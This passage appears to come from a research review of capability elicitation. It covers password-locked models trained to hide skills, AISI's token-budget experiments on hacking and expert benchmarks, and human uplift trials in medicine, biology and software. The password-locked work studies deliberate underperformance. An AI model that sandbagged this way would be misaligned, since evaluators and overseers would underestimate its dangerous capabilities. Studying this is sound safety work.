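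As a third control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers, which don't demonstrate the hidden skill. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, apparently because almost any further training can partly unlock a model. The increase was much smaller than the one from good demonstrations, so it explains only a little of the recovery.

An attacker who can fine-tune a model may not care whether the training recovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. If capability means the best score within a budget, a skill that costs a few dollars to teach counts as much as one the model already had. The difference matters more when the public can reach the model only through a chat window. A lucky prompt might bring out a hidden ability, but a missing one would require training that these users cannot do.

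### From artificial locks to ordinary models

Artificial locks may be unusually easy to undo, because fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially and more fine-tuning can reverse the change. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training small models on a toy task, applying a series of simple functions to four digits. Models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards, though the total was still small.

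The hidden ability was also easy to recover. The locked model had been trained to give strong answers whenever it saw the password, using answers from models specially trained for the task. Its weak answers were imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. An ordinary model may have an ability it was never trained to use in this way, and Greenblatt and colleagues expect that recovering it would take more examples. The password itself seems to matter little, since a model they trained to do mathematics well in English and badly in Spanish was as easy to unlock as the others.

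In other ways, an ordinary model's abilities should be easier to elicit. Nobody has trained it to withhold the answer, and the only obstacle may be a confusing prompt or a short limit on turns, as in the hacking tests that Palisade and Project Zero repeated.

These experiments also cover only part of the elicitation problem. The locked models answered short questions or wrote a single solution, whereas an agent may work for hours with tools. Greenblatt and colleagues say that password-locked models are meant to test whether a method elicits abilities that some prompt could have elicited, and may be of little use for estimating what tools or further training would add. Recovering 100% of the gap on science questions is therefore not evidence that an agent's scaffold is good enough.

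Evaluators also cannot turn recovery fractions into a correction factor. Setting activations to zero recovered 6% of the gap in one Qwen model and 101% in a Gemma model with a similar lock, so the average would be badly wrong for both. If a method fails to recover an ability that a locked model is known to have, it could also fail in a real evaluation. Success on a locked model is harder to generalise from. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses the argument that failed elicitation limits a model's risk. A developer who makes this argument needs separate grounds for thinking that the method would work on that model and task.

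## The AI Security Institute's study of token budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens fails its task, even if it could have finished with more. Raising the limit is the simplest kind of elicitation, since it costs money but takes hardly any skill. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much raising the limit increases scores. They also checked 61 published sources on the benchmarks they used and found that 42 gave no token limit.

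### Six models in one scaffold

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in the same scaffold on five benchmarks with 398 tasks in total. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts. The team also reused AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the totals to seven benchmarks and 12 models, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

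The team made three simple changes to the usual way of testing:

1. Larger budgets. In the main experiment, each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
2. Context compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, at most 200,000 tokens for some of these models. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part and carried on.
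3. Repeated submission. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each one, a prompt invited it to refine the answer or try something different. The attempt ended early if a second model judged that the last three or more submissions were essentially the same.

The two conditions differed in the feedback the model received after submitting an answer. Without feedback, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, the scaffold showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

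### Reading a success curve

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. The first three reach a correct answer after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The success rate is then 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. For N attempts, the curve is

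S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all attempts with κᵢ ≤ t

where sᵢ is the best score of attempt i and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used on reaching that score.

Real performance can fall as the budget grows, but a curve of this kind can't show it, because later mistakes don't cancel an earlier success. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task in which agents estimate redshifts, scored by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and anything below zero is worse than always guessing the average. For agents with no extra information about the task, a larger budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. Agents that knew more about the task's interface improved from −0.61 to −0.38 with the larger budget.

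The low end of a curve may also be misleading. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) points out that one long run is comparable with separate short runs only if the model doesn't adapt to the budget it expects. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. If a model would hurry if it knew it had only 1 million tokens, the curve would understate its score at 1 million and overstate the benefit of raising the budget to 10 million. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.

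To judge whether a curve had flattened by the time it reached the token limit (the cap), McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

In this formula, y is the success rate in percent. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from doubling the token budget into the gain per tenfold increase. If a model solves 58% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 60% within 10 million, g is 2 ÷ 0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The team counted a curve as flat if g was below 1, so this one would count as still rising.

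This threshold is easy to exceed. Each TerminalBench curve is based on 430 attempts (five at each of 86 tasks), and it counts as rising if just two of them first succeed between 5 and 10 million tokens. A curve's slope is therefore more informative than whether it counts as rising.

### Gains from larger budgets

The table compares scores at the upper end of the usual published budget with scores at the study's cap, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. The ± figures describe the spread across models, but the paper doesn't specify whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

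| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
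| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points, but the token budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens is also a generous estimate. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, and models used roughly that many tokens within its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes.

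AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, therefore gives a very different impression. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, and that a larger budget improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. These are probably relative increases, since scores on the exam rose by only 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens.

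The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training. The comparisons for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are approximate because the usual limits count only the text a model writes, while the study's caps also count the text it reads.

HealthBench is the clearest case in which a low token limit was enough, because all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and help little where it can't.

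Larger budgets don't always help in security work either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took finished runs and calculated what each would have scored if it had stopped at $0.80. Success rose with spending on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but on BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models.

### Why some curves stopped rising

The curves of all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. The results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

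The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance plateaus past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. This suggests that the curves still rising at AISI's token caps would eventually flatten too, but it doesn't show at how many tokens.

A performance curve can flatten even when the model has tokens left. On SWE-Bench Pro with oracle feedback, only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens, while 31% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so doubling the cap would have changed almost nothing. To find out whether the models could solve more of these tasks, testers would have to change what the models do when they get stuck. On TerminalBench without feedback, over a third of attempts used all 10 million tokens, so the cap was a real obstacle there.

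Evaluators can easily check whether a limit may have lowered a model's score by looking at how its failed runs ended. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit a limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Another hit one on 19%, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The first model's score is much more likely to be too low, so comparing the two scores directly is likely to understate its relative ability.

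### Whether newer models lose more

McFadyen and colleagues concluded that fixed budgets can increasingly understate what models can do as they advance. To find out why, they split the improvement between older and newer models into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent attempts, which excludes one lucky success.
- Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
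- Efficiency is how few tokens it writes in solving them.

The next table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty. The token figures are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens written per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
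| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No significant change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No significant change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No significant change | 49% fewer |

Newer models often solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. That could distort the efficiency figures, so the team repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. Newer models still generated fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks, although the reduction on capture-the-flag tasks shrank to about 60%.

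If newer models were only more efficient, a tight budget would exaggerate their progress, because they would finish within the limit and older models wouldn't. But a tight budget hides gains in reach when the newly solvable tasks need more tokens than the limit allows. Whether a fixed budget understates newer models more than older ones depends on which effect is larger.

The study's correlations give strong support to the claim that newer models gain more from extra tokens on capture-the-flag hacking tasks, some support on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and almost none on the other three benchmarks. Kendall's τ compares every pair of models and is 1 if the newer one always gains more, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if it always gains less. For the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, measured from the point where a model begins to succeed, τ was 0.94 on capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on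 both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the rest. With six models, chance alone would produce a τ at least as far from zero as 0.60 about 14% of the time.

Newer models also tended to gain less from submitting again on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they got more answers right the first time. On all five main benchmarks, they tended to gain less from starting afresh several times.

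AISI also estimated time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The frontier's gain was much larger in hours but similar as a multiple, about seven times compared with six.

For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

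The estimates at the frontier are shaky because AISI has few long tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of over eight hours on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. This seems inconsistent with the later estimate of a 2-hour frontier horizon at that budget, though that estimate comes from a fitted trend and may not include the same models. AISI knows the 2.5 million limit understates what models can do, but keeps it for tracking progress because without it the best models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated.

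### Hacking tasks and their cost

AISI first saw large gains from bigger token budgets in hacking tests it ran with Irregular, a security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

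Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds 4 points, the next 4 points take another 10 million tokens and the 4 after that take 20 million. Each gain therefore costs more than the last, but even at the 50 million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. An attacker with one target would need to pay for only a few attempts, so most attackers could afford more tokens per task than many evaluators allow.

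The second cybersecurity benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In the May tests, with budgets of up to 100 million, Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the exercise began after the attacker had gained access.

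### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. An agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task.

The relation is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. AISI's summary doesn't specify which quantity is raised to that power, but its examples fit better if human time is proportional to tokens raised to it. A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need between 10 and 27 times as many tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) found a similar relation between models' time horizons and the number of tokens they used for reasoning, with a horizon ten times as long going with about 15 times as many tokens.

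A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This biases scores downward, because the cap can only turn successes into failures, and it does so mostly on the tasks that would reveal the most advanced abilities.

The finding doesn't mean that a model can solve any task with enough tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects. A big software project takes more tokens than a small one because there is more code to write. Using more tokens on the same project may also improve the result, but the gain may be small. Redwood Research gives the example of a field in which eight times the computing only doubles the time horizon. A token cap below the minimum the work requires makes success impossible for any model, so evaluators should remove it first. It is harder to decide how many tokens to allow beyond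 that minimum.

AISI has tested the relation only on software and hacking tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. METR's results also suggest that scores on some software tasks stop rising at high token budgets.

### Many attempts at the same task

Instead of one long attempt, testers can pay for several shorter ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

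1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An evaluation that allowed only one attempt would usually make the model look incapable of the task.

The formula works for one task but not for the average over a benchmark. A model that scores 5% may have a 5% chance on every task, in which case 20 attempts at each task would solve about 64% of them. Or it may always solve one task in 20 and never solve the rest, in which case 20 attempts at each would still solve 5%.

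McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same number of tokens in total. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total tokens needed before ten attempts did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
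| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

If every question on Humanity's Last Exam had the same 41.7% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved over 99% of the questions. They actually solved 60.6%, partly because each attempt had fewer tokens, but probably also because some questions were far beyond the models.

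The two benchmarks that gained most are also the ones where users would have the most trouble picking out the right answer. A programmer can test ten versions of a program, but a patient given ten different pieces of medical advice can't easily tell which is best, so the extra answers may not help.

Software can choose among the answers, with limited success. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues that METR quotes, found that when answers can't be checked automatically, taking a majority vote or having another model rate them stops helping after several hundred attempts.

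More attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4o-mini graded both of these benchmarks, so the team had two stronger models regrade a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, an error rate that could account for at most half a point of the gain from ten attempts. It had rejected 12% of the correct answers, so the reported scores were, if anything, too low.

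Grading errors are a greater concern on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini scored 17% of submissions more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low, on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. They would in an average, but a task counts as solved if its best attempt scores above 0.38, and the best of ten noisy scores is likely to be too high. Some of HealthBench's 28-point gain may therefore come from grading error.

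### Help the model may not have in use

The main objection to the study is that both oracle feedback and the scoring rule give models credit they might not earn in real use. A model that is told its answer is incorrect can keep trying until it succeeds. Even without feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, although a real user would have to know which one to trust. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise argues that, in experiments on self-correction, using the true answers to decide when a model should stop changes the problem. It also argues that evaluators should record the correct answers a model changes to wrong ones, as well as the errors it corrects.

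Oracle feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting repeatedly raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The team had removed multiple-choice questions to stop models from trying every option, but a model could still work through the possibilities if the answer was, say, a small whole number. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback added 2 to 4 points and had no significant effect on eventual success.

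Allowing repeated submissions also changes the comparison with published scores, which are usually based on one answer when the number allowed is reported at all. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token budget added 0.3 points, while allowing more than one submission added 14.4. The effect of the larger budget alone would suggest that the usual test misses almost nothing a model can do.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how much their results depended on scoring each attempt by its best submission. They rescored the attempts made without feedback, using the first submission and then the last, which they consider closer to ordinary use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers, but this can be true only of the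 last submission, because the first scored 12.7 points lower than the best.

The main patterns in the comparison of long and parallel attempts held under all three rules. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. Users who don't know the correct answers might therefore still get part of the benefit.

The team calls its results a conservative lower bound because it used one simple scaffold and no techniques tailored to each benchmark. The choice of scaffold supports that description, but counting the best submission could push a score above what a user would get on tasks where nobody can check the answer. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that oracle feedback is most realistic where an outside check exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less so for open-ended expert questions.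 The objection is therefore weak for the hacking results, since an attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, but much stronger for the 11.9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Without feedback the gain was 8.3 points, and even that depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer.

In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic use of large amounts of computing. These results support that proposal for hacking, because the extra computing is cheap and the attacker can check whether the hack worked. A framework that covers expert advice would also need to account for whether the user knows enough to choose between the model's answers.

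## Experts, novices and the model working alone

Most AI evaluations test the model without a user. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model, what to ask next and which answer to believe, and poor choices may leave much of the model's ability unused. An evaluator who probes a model by hand could make the same mistakes, so the model might look more capable to a skilled tester than to an unskilled one.

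To measure what users get from a model, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least three conditions: people working without the model, the model working alone, and people working with it. The average scores give two ratios:

Uplift = people with the model ÷ people alone

Synergy = people with the model ÷ the better of people alone and the model alone

Suppose people score 10% alone, the model scores 60% alone, and people using the model score 30%. Uplift is 3 (30/10), so the model has helped a lot. But synergy is only 0.5 (30/60), because people would have scored twice as high by submitting the model's answers unchanged. Few studies include a fourth condition in which experts use the same model, which would show whether better users can close the gap between 30% and 60%.

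### Members of the public with medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK on ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing one of five courses of action (from self-care to calling an ambulance) and naming the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a health website.

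When given the full scenario without a user, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. On naming conditions, uplift over the control group was therefore below 1, and synergy relative to the models alone was at most 0.36.

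In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time. So about 26 of the 60 missing percentage points were lost because the models didn't suggest a relevant condition, and the other 34 because users left a correct suggestion out of their answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 users supplied more later.

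Users were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users included an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 39% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The 60-point gap may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favours a model that writes a long list over a person who names one or two conditions. The course of action had a single right answer, and the gap on that question was about 12 points. With Llama 3, that smaller gap was not statistically significant.

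Bean and colleagues tested whether a second model could replace recruited participants by playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real users, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard.

The experiment ran in late 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models would probably score higher alone, but the researchers weren't sure whether users would also do better or fall further behind the model working alone.

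### Biology novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people more time and better models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task, either with or without models. Everyone could search the web. Those with models could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and several others, and compare their answers.

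The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On most of the benchmarks where the researchers had both scores, the best model working alone beat the novices who used models. The table shows four benchmarks, including the two exceptions. The last column divides the novices' score by the model's.

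| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

Humanity's Last Exam is the only one of the four on which people clearly improved on the models working alone, and that result is open to doubt. A few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The novices could also search the web, while the models working alone answered a plain prompt, apparently without any tools. Better elicitation would probably have raised the models' scores alone, so the table may understate how much of the models' ability the novices failed to draw out.

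Much of the loss seems to have come from the novices' own judgement. About 83% of those with models tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. When novices were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices who had models with experts who worked without them. The novices scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7% to 22.2%) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (25.3% to 32.5%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Because the experts had no access to models, nobody knows whether experts would have got more out of the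 models than the novices did.

### Biology novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, with no human guidance beyond safety training.

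This was far larger than earlier company trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, as having run a human uplift trial, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 40% and 19%.

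They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. It estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a modest harm to a considerable benefit. People with models also got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with models than without.

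A null result is most useful when it excludes an effect large enough to matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold uplift as an example. The trial makes an uplift that large very unlikely for these participants and models, but it doesn't exclude a twofold uplift. The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

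The trial used mid-2025 models, mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 arrived in its last few weeks. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, but results from written tasks suggest that newer models help people more. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people writing laboratory protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. No one produced a complete protocol.

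It is also unclear whether the trial was easier or harder than doing the same work in real life. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they couldn't study between sessions or ask another person for help. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether randomized trials overestimate or underestimate the real effects.

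### Experts using a model

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would get more from the same model because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. This is plausible, but experts may also trust their own judgement over the model's when the model is right. Among the biology novices working at computers, those who deferred more to the model did better.

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well by itself. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for radiologists, who read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

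*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 participants. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85% of the students with a model found the diagnosis and none of the others did.

In these trials, the public gained nothing, students gained a lot, and physicians, who already knew most of the answers, gained little. Differences in expertise could explain this pattern, but so could the different cases and measures the trials used. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give all three groups the same model and the same cases.

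In biology, a few companies have had experts write plans or protocols with a model's help, but there seems to be no laboratory trial with experts. GovAI recommends that researchers start piloting designs for such trials now, since they will be substantially harder to run.

### Practice with the tool

All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the laboratory trial. Some then used the models heavily and others hardly at all. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell-culture task, the only one with enough successes to analyse (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Prior experience with language models made no significant difference to the benefit either. Both results are too imprecise to exclude a useful effect. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit of practice.

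Software development provides more detailed evidence. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

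The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

Lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used it before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI did not change the result much, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use.

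AI seemed to make developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience about 25% faster, but that figure came from one person. After the paper appeared, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling Becker and colleagues that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks brought the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

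A speedup after long practice would also be hard to interpret. Developers who rely on AI may get slower at working without it, so the measured benefit could grow even if they got no better at using the tool.

Familiarity with the work, unlike familiarity with the tool, seemed to matter. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. This can happen even when experts get equally good output from a model, because they are faster on their own and the same output saves them less time.

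METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). This difference is weak evidence that experience helps, because the intervals overlap and the returning developers had chosen to come back.

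METR considers these data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

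Users' estimates of how much a model helps them are a poor substitute for measurement, as the first trial showed. In METR's (2026) May survey, participants typically reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew that earlier estimates had differed from measured results, gave the lowest estimates. Ratings may not reflect differences in skill either. In *ExPerT* (2026), novices and experts rated a model's help about equally, between 5.8 and 6.4 out of 7.

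Hours of use may predict so little because users, like clinicians estimating blood loss, get little feedback.

### Red-teamers with different levels of skill

No published study seems to have compared the results of experienced and inexperienced red-teamers who had the same model, goals and amount of time. Such a comparison would provide direct evidence of whether expertise improves elicitation.

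The closest evidence does not directly compare how well experts, novices and models working alone elicit hidden capabilities. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports interviews with professionals, who were looking for ways a model could fail, and hobbyists, who often just wanted to make it obey, but the researchers did not score anyone's performance. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expert guidance made an attack search more successful than random search on every susceptible model, though it mostly amplified weaknesses that random search had already exposed. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated red-teamer succeeded more often on average than human ones, with the caveat that people may still come up with kinds of attack that it would not.

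In capability evaluations, too, it is a reasonable guess that experienced evaluators come closer to a model's true capability, but there is little direct evidence for it. Palisade's hacking competition was too easy to show whether extra work on an agent helped. Researchers could run a better test by giving testers of varying experience the same budget and a password-locked model, then measuring how much of the hidden ability each one recovered.

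### Which user matters for which threat

A trial with novices measures what novices can get from a model. This is close to the right measure if the worry is an untrained person working alone, because such a person would have the same trouble asking the right questions, spotting wrong answers and carrying out instructions by hand. A benchmark score for the model alone doesn't account for these difficulties, so it could greatly overstate the danger.

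The same trial is no reason to worry less about a team of trained scientists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and could pay an engineer to build a good scaffold. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. If an AI agent could carry out an attack with hardly any human involvement, as in some hacking tests, a user's lack of skill would not limit it, and the score of the model alone would be the better guide.

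Averages can mislead even when attackers are untrained, because the most capable few matter more than the typical one. If none of 77 participants had succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8% at the 95% confidence level, or up to 38 successes among 1,000 people who tried.

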